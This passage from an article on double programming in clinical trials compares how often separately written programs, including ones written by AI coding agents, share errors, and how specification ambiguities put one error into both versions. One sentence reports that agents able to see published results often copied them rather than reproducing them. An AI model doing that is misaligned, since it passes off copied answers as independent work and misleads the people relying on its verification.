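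Accuracy made a larger difference. Using the first type of probe instead of the models' written yes-or-no answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the improvement came from the first term of the formula, p1·p2, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the term containing the correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the probes were trained on labelled claims and the written answers were not.

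The same arithmetic applies when a team chooses a model for the validating version. Suppose the production version is wrong on 5% of values:

| Validating version | Its error rate | ρ | Both wrong | Only the validating version wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original choice | 10% | 0.36 | 2.9% | 7.1% |
| More different | 10% | 0.26 | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| More accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| More accurate, with more similar errors | 5% | 0.50 | 2.6% | 2.4% |

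The more accurate model misses slightly fewer errors than the more different one and causes less than half as many false alarms. Its accuracy also limits shared errors, because a validating version that is wrong on 1% of values can share errors on at most that 1%, however similar the two models are. The last row shows the risk that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues identified, which is that much of the gain disappears if better models also make more similar mistakes.

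Gorbett and colleagues' result may also understate how much a team gains from using two different models when both are accurate. Their probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of claims, so two probes would often be wrong on the same claim even if their errors were unrelated. At an error rate of 1%, unrelated errors rarely coincide, and nearly all joint errors come from the correlation. Reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut joint errors by about 27%, from 0.37% of values to 0.27%.

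To make that choice, the team needs tasks with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from verdicts alone how many agreed claims are false, because two models that share an error look the same as two models that are right. The exception is when both models contradict themselves in the same way. If both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share an error. Similarly, two versions of a trial analysis must both be wrong if they report more participants with headaches than the trial had, but this check would miss a wrong count that was plausible.

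### What these tests leave open about code

None of these correlations can be used directly in the formula for double programming. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, but a program can get an average blood pressure wrong in many ways. The 60% match rate that Kim and colleagues found is therefore probably too high for unrelated bugs in numerical results. It may be too low for errors caused by a misread rule, which can make both programs wrong in exactly the same way.

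Chen's results suggest that open-ended tasks also differ in how often all the models fail together. When the models had to write their own answers to a set of science questions, they all got the same 12.7% of the questions wrong, a higher share than when they chose from a list. On programming tasks that Chen graded by running the code, they all failed the same 7.9% of tasks. The programs for a given task may have failed with different outputs, though, which a comparison would have caught.

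The models in Gorbett and colleagues' study also gave one-word verdicts, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. An agent that runs and revises its code should remove many errors that crash the program or produce absurd results. It is less likely to remove a misreading if the code still runs and the results look plausible, so agents could make fewer errors overall while a larger share of the remaining errors match across versions.

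A program also applies one rule to thousands of rows. If both versions misread the rule for partial dates, they are wrong for every participant with a partial date and right for everyone else. A single shared mistake can therefore look like hundreds of correlated errors, or like none if the data contain no partial dates. Measuring shared mistakes requires running actual programs on many inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) does this for 12 models and 224 programming problems, and Ron and colleagues do it in their experiment with coding agents.

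## Do separately written programs fail on different inputs?

Long before AI agents existed, engineers tested software without known correct outputs by running two separately written programs on many inputs. They assumed that any output on which the two agreed was right. Knight and Leveson examined that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) by having 27 people write the same program and comparing every version with a trusted reference. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents.

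### Twenty-seven programmers, a million inputs

The programmers were graduate and final-year students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read up to 100 radar points and check them against 15 conditions, such as whether three successive points fit inside a circle of a given size. It then had to combine the answers to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. It produced 241 yes-or-no outputs in the process.

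Knight and Leveson tried to rule out simple explanations for shared mistakes. They rewrote the specification because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and they supplied a function for comparing decimal numbers so that rounding would not cause false disagreements. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and each got a different set because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The students logged an average of about 48 hours per program on reading, design and debugging.

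All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference. Twenty-three programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst program failed on 9,656 inputs.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate, p. If failures are unrelated, the chance that no program fails on a given input is (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − p27). The chance that exactly one fails has a similar formula, and the remainder is what matters:

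P(at least two fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Multiplying by a million gives the expected number of inputs on which at least two programs fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post by the software researcher Derek Jones, estimates this number at about 127. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher.

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
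|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Programs that students wrote at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them and on 613 others. If their failures had been unrelated, the two programs would probably have had none in common. A team that used them as its production and validating versions would have seen hundreds of discrepancies on the 613 other inputs, but it might have seen none of the Virginia program's errors.

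### Slips and misunderstandings

The programs contained 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson's examples of unshared faults are slips. One student typed y[i] where the calculation needed y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. Another forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, which caused 607 failures.

The examples of shared faults are misunderstandings of mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the supplied function kept only six significant digits. Near 180 degrees, a small change in an angle barely changes its cosine, so borderline cases could come out wrong.

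Programs that shared a misunderstanding did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that had it, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line mistake, by contrast, caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the code and also found apparently different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs. They concluded that some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of a solution. Trials have such cases too. If a participant joins, takes one dose and leaves on the same day, one program might choose the wrong baseline while another miscounts the days of treatment. Both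 programs would then be wrong about the same participant because of unrelated mistakes.

Critics, including N-version programming co-inventor Algirdas Avizienis, argued that more disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics' own experiments had never tested for independence. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs did, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

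Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that a group of programs gives a wrong answer only if their wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a majority has also failed, because it gives no answer. Joseph's definition suits double programming better. For a trial team, the 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on the number that comparing all the outputs would have missed.

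### Is a second version still worth having?

In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) argued that several separately developed versions are more reliable than one "good" version, even though their failures are related, and that they are cost-effective in the long run.

The data from the 27 programs partly support him. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three failed on about 37, an improvement by a factor of 19. Without the worst program, the factor was only 11, so much of the original gain came from outvoting one bad program. In the NASA experiment, the factor ranged from 2 to 64 depending on the test conditions, and was generally smaller when the individual programs were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded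 that nobody can know in advance how much a particular project will gain.

Double programming has only two versions and no vote, so the useful number is how often the second program fails on an input where the first has failed. The table of joint failures gives the average. Each input counts once for every pair of programs that failed on it, so an input on which three programs failed counts three times, and one on which four failed counts six times. The total is 4,550 joint failures among 351 possible pairs, or about 13 per pair. The average program failed about 700 times, so a second program chosen at random would have failed on about 2% of the inputs where the first failed.

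If the failures had been unrelated, the average pair would have shared about 0.4 of them instead of 13. Assuming independence therefore underestimated shared failures by a factor of more than 30, but the average second program would still have exposed about 98% of the first one's failures. The average also does not describe pairs like the Virginia and Irvine programs, and a team cannot know whether it has such a pair.

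### The same experiment with AI agents

Ron and colleagues kept the original specification, the 15 worked examples, the 200-test admission rule and the million random inputs. They replaced the students with five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each combination wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust.

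Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, 5 crashed and 4 gave a wrong output in the admission tests. The other 48 went on to the main test:

| | Human programmers, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Average failures per million inputs | About 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
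| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were unrelated | About 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs were more reliable on average than the students', but the comparison is rough. Jones points out that programs written by people in later studies also had much lower error rates than the students' programs. The specification has been public since 1986, so the models may have learned from it, or from programs written for it, during training.

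Joint failures were ten times as common as expected by chance among the human programs and 3.7 times as common among the AI programs. The lower ratio does not mean that the agents were more independent, because the worst AI program accounts for about 85 of the 115 joint failures expected. It failed so often that many of its failures would have coincided with other programs' failures by chance alone.

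The observed number would hardly fall. Ron and colleagues counted joint failures within each language and found 419 each in Pascal, Python and Rust, where unrelated failures would have produced about 3, 24 and 5. The worst program can belong to only one language, so at least 419 joint failures occurred without it. The total across all the languages was only 429, so the three sets of 419 must consist of almost the same inputs.

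### The wrong circle

Most of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Three of the 15 conditions test whether there are three points that cannot all fit within or on a circle of a given radius. One applies to consecutive points, and the other two apply to points with a set number of others between them. This test requires the minimum enclosing circle, the smallest circle that contains all three points. For the two conditions on separated points, many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

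The smallest circle containing a triangle is the same as its circumcircle when every angle is 90 degrees or less. If one angle is larger, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. The circumcircle still has to pass through that third point, so it is bigger.

The points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 3 centred on (3, 0) contains them all. The circle that passes through all three, the circumcircle, has a radius of 5 and its centre at (3, −4). If the specification limits the radius to 4, the points fit, but a program that checks the circumcircle reports that they don't.

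The faulty program's final output is often still right. The simpler of the two affected conditions is true if any one set of three points fails to fit, and an input can contain many such sets. If the program wrongly finds one set too spread out but another set really is, its answer is still correct. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the admission rule would seldom have caught it.

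Ron and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions seem to be among the hard parts, because they are worded in terms of whether the points can be "contained", with no mention of a circle passing through them.

### Two AI programs at a time

Any two of the 48 programs could have served as a production version and a validating version. That makes 1,128 possible pairs. In 351 of them neither program ever failed, which leaves 777 with something to find:

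| Pair | Number | What a comparison would expose |
|---|---|---|
| One program failed and the other never did | 567 | Every failure |
| Both failed, with no more overlap than chance | 56 | Nearly every failure |
| Both failed, with some overlap | 33 | Part of the failures |
| Both failed on exactly the same inputs | 121 | Possibly nothing |

In nearly three-quarters of the 777 pairs, comparing the two programs would have exposed every failure, mainly because so many programs were correct. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so comparing one of them with any other program would have exposed all of the other program's failures.

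All but one of the 121 pairs in the last row come from a single group of 16 programs that all fail on the same inputs, which makes 120 pairs. The published counts for each combination of languages fit only this arrangement: a group of four Pascal, four Python and eight Rust programs, plus one separate pair. The Rust programs failed only on the two conditions affected by the circumcircle mistake, so the group's shared failures must be on those conditions.

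A third of the admitted programs (16 of 48) therefore shared one mistake. If the production version had been one of them, a validating version picked at random from the other 47 would have had the same mistake about one time in three. Eckhardt and Lee's model describes this situation well, since at least a third of the programs failed on each of 419 inputs, and hardly any failed on nearly all the other inputs.

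This one group also makes the AI programs' failures overlap more than the students' do. On average, the second AI program would have failed on at least 11% of the inputs on which the first failed, compared with 2% for the students' programs. The agents' programs were more reliable, but a second agent's program was less likely to expose the errors that remained. The comparison covers only one specification and the difference comes mostly from one mistake, so 11% is not a general figure for AI code.

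Two programs can fail on the same input but give different wrong outputs. Ron and colleagues counted a failure if any of the 241 outputs was wrong, so one program could have been wrong about one circle condition and its partner about another. Comparing all the outputs would reveal those errors. But if both programs were wrong about the same yes-or-no condition, their answers would match and the comparison wouldn't reveal the error. Ron and colleagues don't report how many pairs gave identical wrong outputs.

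### One bad program and the gain from voting

Ron and colleagues present voting as the practical benefit. They took the majority output of each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The groups averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

As with the students, much of this gain comes from outvoting one very poor program, which caused about 56% of all the failures. The other programs failed 173 times on average. The paper doesn't give the average for groups that exclude the poor program, but its other figures imply between 112 and 140 failures. Voting would then remove between a fifth and a third of the failures, instead of two-thirds.

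Voting cannot help much with the circumcircle mistake, because two programs that make it outvote one that doesn't, which happens in about a quarter of the groups. In double programming, one correct version is enough to reveal the problem. A team with three versions should therefore investigate every disagreement, even when two of them agree.

All these counts also depend on the test inputs. In Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), Jones reran four of the agents' programs with the radar points bunched together instead of spread evenly. The failure rates of three rose, by up to 3.9 times, while the rate of the fourth, a Python program, fell. Changing only the random numbers made a difference of 10–20%. A trial has one dataset, and its participants are not a random sample of all possible inputs. A mistake in handling partial dates might affect nobody in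 one trial and a tenth of the participants in the next, so a match in the first is weak evidence that the same program is safe to reuse in the second.

### Two hundred and twenty-four other problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, by Rodrigo Pato Nogueira and colleagues, reports a much larger study. They had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. They used three styles of prompt and made five attempts at each combination, which produced about 200,000 programs. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as a team would reject a program that obviously didn't work. They also left out problems that were too easy or too hard, so their error rates don't describe ordinary work.

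For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. Suppose one program fails 2 of 10 tests and another fails 3. By chance they would share an average of 2 × 3 / 10 = 0.6 failures. If the second program fails both of the tests that the first fails, the overlap is 2.3 standard deviations above chance. Across all pairs, the overlap averaged 2.0 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Two versions are thus most likely to fail together on unusual values, where a check is most useful.

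They then measured voting. The average program had a reliability of 0.88, meaning the proportion of problems on which it passed every test. A majority of three raised this to 0.90 and a majority of five to 0.91. Unrelated failures would have allowed about 0.95, so voting delivered less than half of the possible gain:

| Three programs from | Share of the possible gain, if the same | Share of the possible gain, if mixed |
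|---|---|---|
| Models | 27% | 44% |
| Languages | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt styles | 41% | 44% |

The share was only 24% with five programs from one model. Asking the same model again is therefore the weakest form of redundancy here, and rewording the request barely helps.

The best combination was also slightly worse than the best model alone. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS reached 0.98 by itself and 0.97 when combined with GPT-4.1 mini. A weaker model does less damage in double programming because it can't outvote the stronger one, but it adds false alarms. The study includes none of the strongest models of 2026, so its reliability figures are probably too low for current systems. It found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which is encouraging for teams that pair two of them. But this conflicts with the multiple-choice studies in which more accurate models made more similar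 mistakes, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but mostly because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. The researchers regard such variety as an illusion of diversity, which is fair when the programs are used for voting.

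Two versions that share a misunderstanding are less dangerous when their outputs differ than when they match, because the comparison then shows a discrepancy. But during reconciliation, a programmer who assumes that one version must be right may change the other to match it, when both need to change.

### Do errors multiply across languages?

Cunningham is more optimistic in *Claude Code 24*. He proposes that Claude Code rebuild an entire analysis in Stata, R and Python, from data cleaning to final estimates, and that an agent then compare the results digit by digit. He treats an agent's coding mistakes as random and assumes that mistakes in one language are unrelated to mistakes in another. On that assumption, if each version had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000, and the chance that they were all wrong in the same way would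 be smaller still.

He limits the method to calculations that give the same result every time. This excludes bootstrapping, which draws repeated random samples from the data, because different languages generate different random numbers. He also recommends a separate audit in which other agents criticise the reasoning behind the code.

The argument works for his main example. To cap a variable at 10, a Stata programmer might write "replace x = 10 if x > 10". Stata treats a missing value as larger than any number, so this command also turns every missing value into a 10. The equivalent commands in R and Python don't, so comparing the results would reveal the difference. A second version is also unlikely to repeat a typo, such as y[i] for y[j], in the same place.

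The circumcircle mistake does not appear to have depended on the programming language. Pairs of programs in different languages failed on identical inputs about as often as pairs in the same language (81 of 761 pairs and 40 of 367, both just under 11%). The agent system made more difference, with identical failures in 15% of pairs from the same system and 10% of pairs from different ones.

Adding a third program helped, but its language did not matter. All three programs belong to the group of 16 in 3.2% of cases, whether we take one in each language or any three regardless of language.

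Multiplying error rates gives the right answer here only if they are the rates for this particular mistake. It occurred in 4 of the 13 Pascal programs, 4 of the 18 Python programs and 8 of the 17 Rust programs, and those fractions multiply to 3.2%. But nobody would know them without a reference to check against. A team might know the overall failure rate, which for these programs was about 0.04% of inputs. Cubing that rate predicts a joint failure on one input in 17 billion, whereas the circumcircle alone caused one on about one input in 74,000.

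Cunningham's procedure uses the same agent for all three languages, whereas the 48 programs came from many models. In the study of contest problems, mixing models improved voting far more than mixing languages did, which suggests that the procedure would gain more from varying the model than the language. Mixing languages did help a little in that study, which covers many more kinds of mistake than the circumcircle error.

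Evidence from human programmers supports the same conclusion. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* cites Brilliant and colleagues for the view that using different programming languages would do little to reduce shared faults. Prokop also reviewed 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023, mostly in aerospace, and attributed none to a language or compiler. In 40% of them, the program had no code for the situation that arose. But these incidents happened after testing, so engineers may already have caught the slips that a second language would reveal.

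Separately written statistical programs can also share a mistake. Suppose a trial measures the blood pressure of 100 participants five times each, and an agent analyses the 500 readings as if they came from 500 different people. The confidence interval will usually be too narrow, because readings from one person tend to be alike. Programs written in R, SAS and Python could all run this analysis without error and produce identical intervals.

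These experiments suggest that a team adding one more version would gain more from using a different, accurate model than from using a different programming language. A second language is still useful where the risk lies in the software itself, such as a faulty package or an unexpected rule for missing values. In either case, someone who knows the method still needs to check that the program performs the right analysis.

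## How does a shared specification put one error in both versions?

A team can use a different model or language for the second version, but both versions still follow the same specification. Finnemeyer and Phares list "inability to detect specification-level errors" among the inherent limits of double programming, but it can detect some of these errors.

A specification is wrong if it contains a clear rule that doesn't do what the trial needs, and both programmers reproduce the error by following it. It is ambiguous if a rule has more than one reasonable reading, in which case the two versions may differ and expose the problem. It is incomplete if it has no rule for a case that occurs in the data. Each programmer then fills the gap, often from habit, and two programmers with the same habit will fill it the same way.

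### A headache in November

Suppose a participant takes the first dose on 11 November 2019 and reports a headache that began that month, without giving the day. The headache belongs in the table of side effects only if it is treatment-emergent. It's unclear whether it began before or after the first dose, so the programmer needs a rule for classifying it.

The usual rule is to fill in the earliest possible date, according to admiral's *Date and Time Imputation*, the guide to an R package for building ADaM datasets. That gives 1 November, ten days before the first dose, so the headache is left out of the table. The guide warns about this and describes a setting that uses the first-dose date instead when the event and the first dose fall in the same month. PHUSE's *Imputing Partial Dates* recommends the same exception, so that programmers "assume the worst" about when an adverse event started.

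A programmer could also leave the date blank. admiral's function for flagging treatment-emergent events counts an event with no start date, unless the event ended before treatment began (pharmaverse's *Derive treatment emergent analysis flag*). The three approaches give different results for headaches that were still going on after the first dose and didn't get worse:

| Recorded start | First of the month | First of the month, or the first-dose date if the month is the same | Date left blank |
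|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| November 2019 | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| December 2019 | Counted | Counted | Counted |

Leaving the date blank discards the month, so even a headache that certainly began before treatment is counted. PHUSE's rule avoids that mistake, though it also counts some headaches that really began on 3 November.

Now suppose the trial's statisticians want PHUSE's rule. What the comparison shows for the November headache depends on what the specification contains:

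| Fault | Rule in the specification | Production version | Validating version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Use the first of the month" | Not counted | Not counted | Match |
| Ambiguous, read differently | "Fill in missing days conservatively" | Not counted | Counted | Discrepancy |
| Ambiguous, read alike | "Fill in missing days conservatively" | Not counted | Not counted | Match |
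| Silent, different habits | None | Not counted | Counted | Discrepancy |
| Silent, same habit | None | Not counted | Not counted | Match |

All three matches are false agreements. More careful programmers would not help with the wrong rule, because following it more carefully makes them both more likely to omit the headache. One of them might notice the problem and object, but then review would have caught it rather than the comparison.

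The ambiguous rule causes a discrepancy only if one programmer takes "conservatively" to mean the earliest date and the other takes it to mean the date that counts against the drug. The data must also contain a partial date in the month of someone's first dose.

When the specification has no rule for partial dates, the software's defaults can determine the result. By default, admiral's date function leaves partial dates blank, so the November headache counts. If the programmer has the function fill them in, the default method is "first", according to the manual page for *impute_dtc_dt*, and the headache no longer counts. Two programmers using the same package could therefore get opposite answers if only one of them turned this setting on.

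### How often people fill a gap differently

A survey that informed PHUSE's *Recommended Definition of Treatment-Emergent Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives a rough idea of how often two people would disagree. The project team asked 273 people, just over half of them statisticians or statistical programmers, which of 13 cases with complete dates were treatment-emergent. The team deliberately gave no definition, so respondents had to use their own.

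Nearly everyone agreed on the simple cases. But when an event had occurred before treatment and returned during it at the same or lower severity, only 63–70% called it treatment-emergent. Job and experience made no meaningful difference to their answers.

If a share p of programmers would choose one reading and the rest would choose the other, two programmers picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For these recurring events, that probability is 42–47%, so a comparison would miss the gap more than half the time, even though opinion is badly split. With only two readings, the chance of catching the gap can never exceed 50%, and it falls as one reading becomes more popular.

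More complicated rules have more possible readings. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023) asked nine teams to rebuild the group of patients, or cohort, from one published study. That study used insurance records to test whether a class of diabetes drugs, GLP-1 receptor agonists, reduced flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Ostropolets and colleagues chose it partly because its methods section was unusually complete, with a flow chart, a timeline and lists of diagnosis codes.

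The 54 participants had one day. Every team included someone who knew the data and software well and someone with clinical or epidemiological expertise. All the teams used the same software and ready-made sets of drug and diagnosis codes, so they could differ only in the logic they built from the paper. The organisers compared each team's cohort with a master version they had built with the study's original author.

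On average, a team's logic matched the master version on 4 of 10 criteria. The master cohort had 6,196 patients, while the teams' cohorts ranged from 2,159 to 63,619. The median overlap (patients in both cohorts divided by patients in either) was 9.4% between a team and the master version, and 10% between two teams. Yet all the teams were confident that they had translated the paper correctly, according to Ostropolets's slides about the experiment, *OHDSI Reproducibility Challenge* (2022).

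One criterion required "at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters" with diabetes and lung disease in the year before the patient started the drug, based on diagnoses or prescriptions. The teams interpreted it in four ways, disagreeing about whether a prescription could count without a visit, whether both diseases had to appear at the same visits, and whether the year included the day the patient started the drug. The two programs in the earlier example differed on this last question for patients 031 and 087.

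The teams' logic differed so much that comparing any two of them would have exposed a problem. But the teams also all departed from the master version in the same way. The master version accepted a single outpatient diagnosis as enough to establish diabetes, which does not follow from the published sentence, and none of the four readings allowed it. Comparing the teams with each other would not have revealed this difference, though it may have affected few patients, since another criterion already required them to be taking a second diabetes drug.

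This was one study on one day, and the teams worked from a journal article. Trial programmers have a more detailed specification and a statistician to ask, so they should disagree less. A larger experiment, *The reliability of replications*, suggests that many differences in how teams read a description don't change the conclusion. It randomly assigned 85 teams to reproduce a study of immigration and policy preferences either with the original code or from a description. The sign and significance of the result matched in 95.7% of cases with the code and 89.3% without it. Agreement to the second decimal place fell much further, from 76.9% to 48.1%. Double programming requires this closer numerical agreement, so it would flag many differences that readers of the paper would never notice.

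### Specification faults in N-version programming

Engineers had found the same weakness in software for reactors and aircraft. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, concluded from a series of N-version experiments that the specification was the main cause of the faults the versions shared.

Specification faults were also harder to remove. In one experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 10 of those 12 remained, compared with 8 of the other 92. This is probably because testers often work out the expected answer from the same document as the programmers.

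In another experiment, the Project on Diverse Software, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. Every fault found by comparing the finished programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five faults were in only one version, and two were each shared by two versions. Comparison with the third version still exposed the shared faults. If the project had written only two of the three versions, each shared fault would have had a one-in-three chance of being in both.

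A later rerun of the project showed that even that count was too low. It found another fault, caused by an incorrect acceptance test, that the original, supposedly perfect programs shared.

Ambiguity can also lead programmers to the same error. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a test with 20 versions, in which seven faults were similar across versions. Most were trivial and easy to catch by testing. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

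These experiments traced shared faults to the specification in retrospect. Measuring its contribution properly would require varying the specification alone. Derek Jones of Shape of Code wrote in June 2026 that people often suspect the shared specification, but he knew of no published study of how much it matters.

### Do AI models agree silently more often than people?

AI models may fill gaps in a specification more uniformly than people do, because one convention is often far more common than the others in the training data they share. Models also use the same popular libraries, with the same defaults. Human programmers know those conventions too, but they also have habits from particular companies, colleagues and past trials. If 65% of people but 95% of AI sessions chose the same reading, comparing the two versions would expose the gap in 46% of human pairs and 9.5% of AI pairs.

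The 95% figure is invented, and the idea is still a hypothesis. In the circumcircle error, a third of the AI programs used a familiar construction instead of the right one. That fits the hypothesis, but it is a single case.

The best support comes from *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), which compared human teams with the agents Codex and Claude Code on the same social-science question and data. The humans made 32 analytic choices that neither agent made, while only 4 choices were common in both agents and rare among the humans. One of the 4 was plain ordinary least squares, the most basic form of regression, which appeared in 84% of Codex's models and 60% of Claude Code's but in fewer than 10% of the humans'. Part of the difference may come from the study's design, because both agents received the same prompt while the human teams worked under different assigned conditions.

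Other experiments, by contrast, found that AI agents diverge. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) repeated an earlier study of many human analysts with AI agents and found that the agents did not converge on one solution. Human researchers also make most of the choices that separated the agents. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents with the same data and hypothesis reached sharply different conclusions. Much of that variation came from instructions to adopt different personas, which changed the share of runs supporting the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points. Two sessions with the same neutral instructions would probably differ less.

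All three experiments let the analyst choose the method, but a trial specification does not. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel. It tested whether agents could reproduce published results from a description of the methods, using 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had already classed as fully reproducible. A model extracted the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables. Agents then wrote new Python code using only this description and the data. They had no access to the paper, its code or its results, because agents that could see the results in early tests often copied them.

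Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and agent software, with models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5. Depending on the combination, 78–91% of the reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the originals, while guessing "positive" every time would have been right 68% of the time. The share of coefficients that fell within the original 95% confidence interval ranged from just over half with the worst combination to over 80% with the best, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode. These figures exclude the coefficients that the agents failed to produce, which averaged 18%.

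The best combinations reproduced just over a fifth of tables almost exactly, with the average cell within 2% of the original. These results are impressive for reproducing research but well short of what double programming needs.

For the tables that were reproduced poorly, another AI agent compared the new code with the original and traced each difference to a cause. It attributed the largest share to problems in the papers and the next largest to mistakes by the reimplementing agents. Kohler and colleagues conclude that most errors were due to underspecified methods. But that conclusion relies on the AI agent's classification, and the errors attributed to the papers also include cases where a paper contradicts its own code.

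They also give three examples of agents filling the same gap differently. One paper didn't explain how its data recorded political parties. Claude Code assumed the code for Democrats was 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Another paper didn't say which version of a test statistic it used. Claude Code used the version a Python library supplied, while GPT-5.4 worked out the intended one by hand. Comparing the two agents would have exposed the gap in each example.

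But Kohler and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate differences. To test the hypothesis, they would have needed to count how often two agents filled a gap in the same wrong way, and they did not. They also ran two of the agents three times on 20 of the papers, and about half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs of the same agent. Two sessions of one model are therefore less alike than the hypothesis might suggest, although some of the variation will be ordinary mistakes rather than different readings.

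### Remedies and what they miss

The easiest remedy is for each programmer to read the protocol and the statistical analysis plan separately before writing any code. Each could also write down the result they expect for a few invented records, such as the October, November and December headaches. Comparing those answers takes minutes and can reveal differences in interpretation even when the real data contain no partial dates. Starting from the protocol may also help them notice when a clear rule in the variable specification defeats the purpose of the analysis.

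Each programmer can also hand in a list of ambiguities in the specification, as an AI model did in a test at Merck, where it flagged 11. In aircraft-control experiments described by Bishop, when a team found a problem in the specification, a coordinator sent a correction to every team and checked that they had acted on it. In the first of these experiments, only 2 of 93 faults were shared specification faults, one due to illegible text and the other to a team that missed a correction. In the next, no specification faults remained after acceptance testing, though the testing was also more thorough than in earlier experiments.

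A poor specification can overwhelm this process. Teams in a NASA experiment asked an average of 150 questions each, compared with 11 in one of the better-run experiments. Programmers can also list only the gaps they notice. The nine confident teams would probably have left out many of theirs, and two sessions of one model might overlook the same gap. The coordinator's answers go into both versions, so a wrong answer puts the same error in both.

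Having different authors write two specifications from the same protocol goes further because the comparison can expose a rule that is clear but wrong, such as when one author writes "use the first of the month" and the other writes PHUSE's rule. Bishop doubts that this should be routine, since the two specifications may not be equivalent, and he expects most projects to use a single good one. Differences between the specifications matter less in a trial, where the team can stop and ask which author was right. The team would still have to pay a second statistician and work through a longer list of discrepancies, and two authors who start from the same company template may copy the same bad rule. An AI model could draft the second specification with little effort, but it may use the same conventional default as the first author.

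Machine-readable rules deal best with ambiguity. Bishop reports that relatively formal notations reduced faults caused by incomplete and ambiguous specifications. Ostropolets and colleagues and Kohler and colleagues go further, arguing that the code, rather than the written description, should be the authoritative record of an analysis. However, if both programmers run the same coded rule, comparing their results tests only the rest of the program. A formal rule can also hide a gap, as admiral's default of "first" does when the author never considered which day to use. A template that produces an error until someone fills in every setting would avoid that.

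Independent versions don't help if everyone has agreed to compute the wrong thing. Bishop warns that relying too heavily on multiple versions may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification", and suggests putting some of the effort into a system that does the job in a different way. In a trial, that means going back to the scientific question, such as whether the drug causes headaches.

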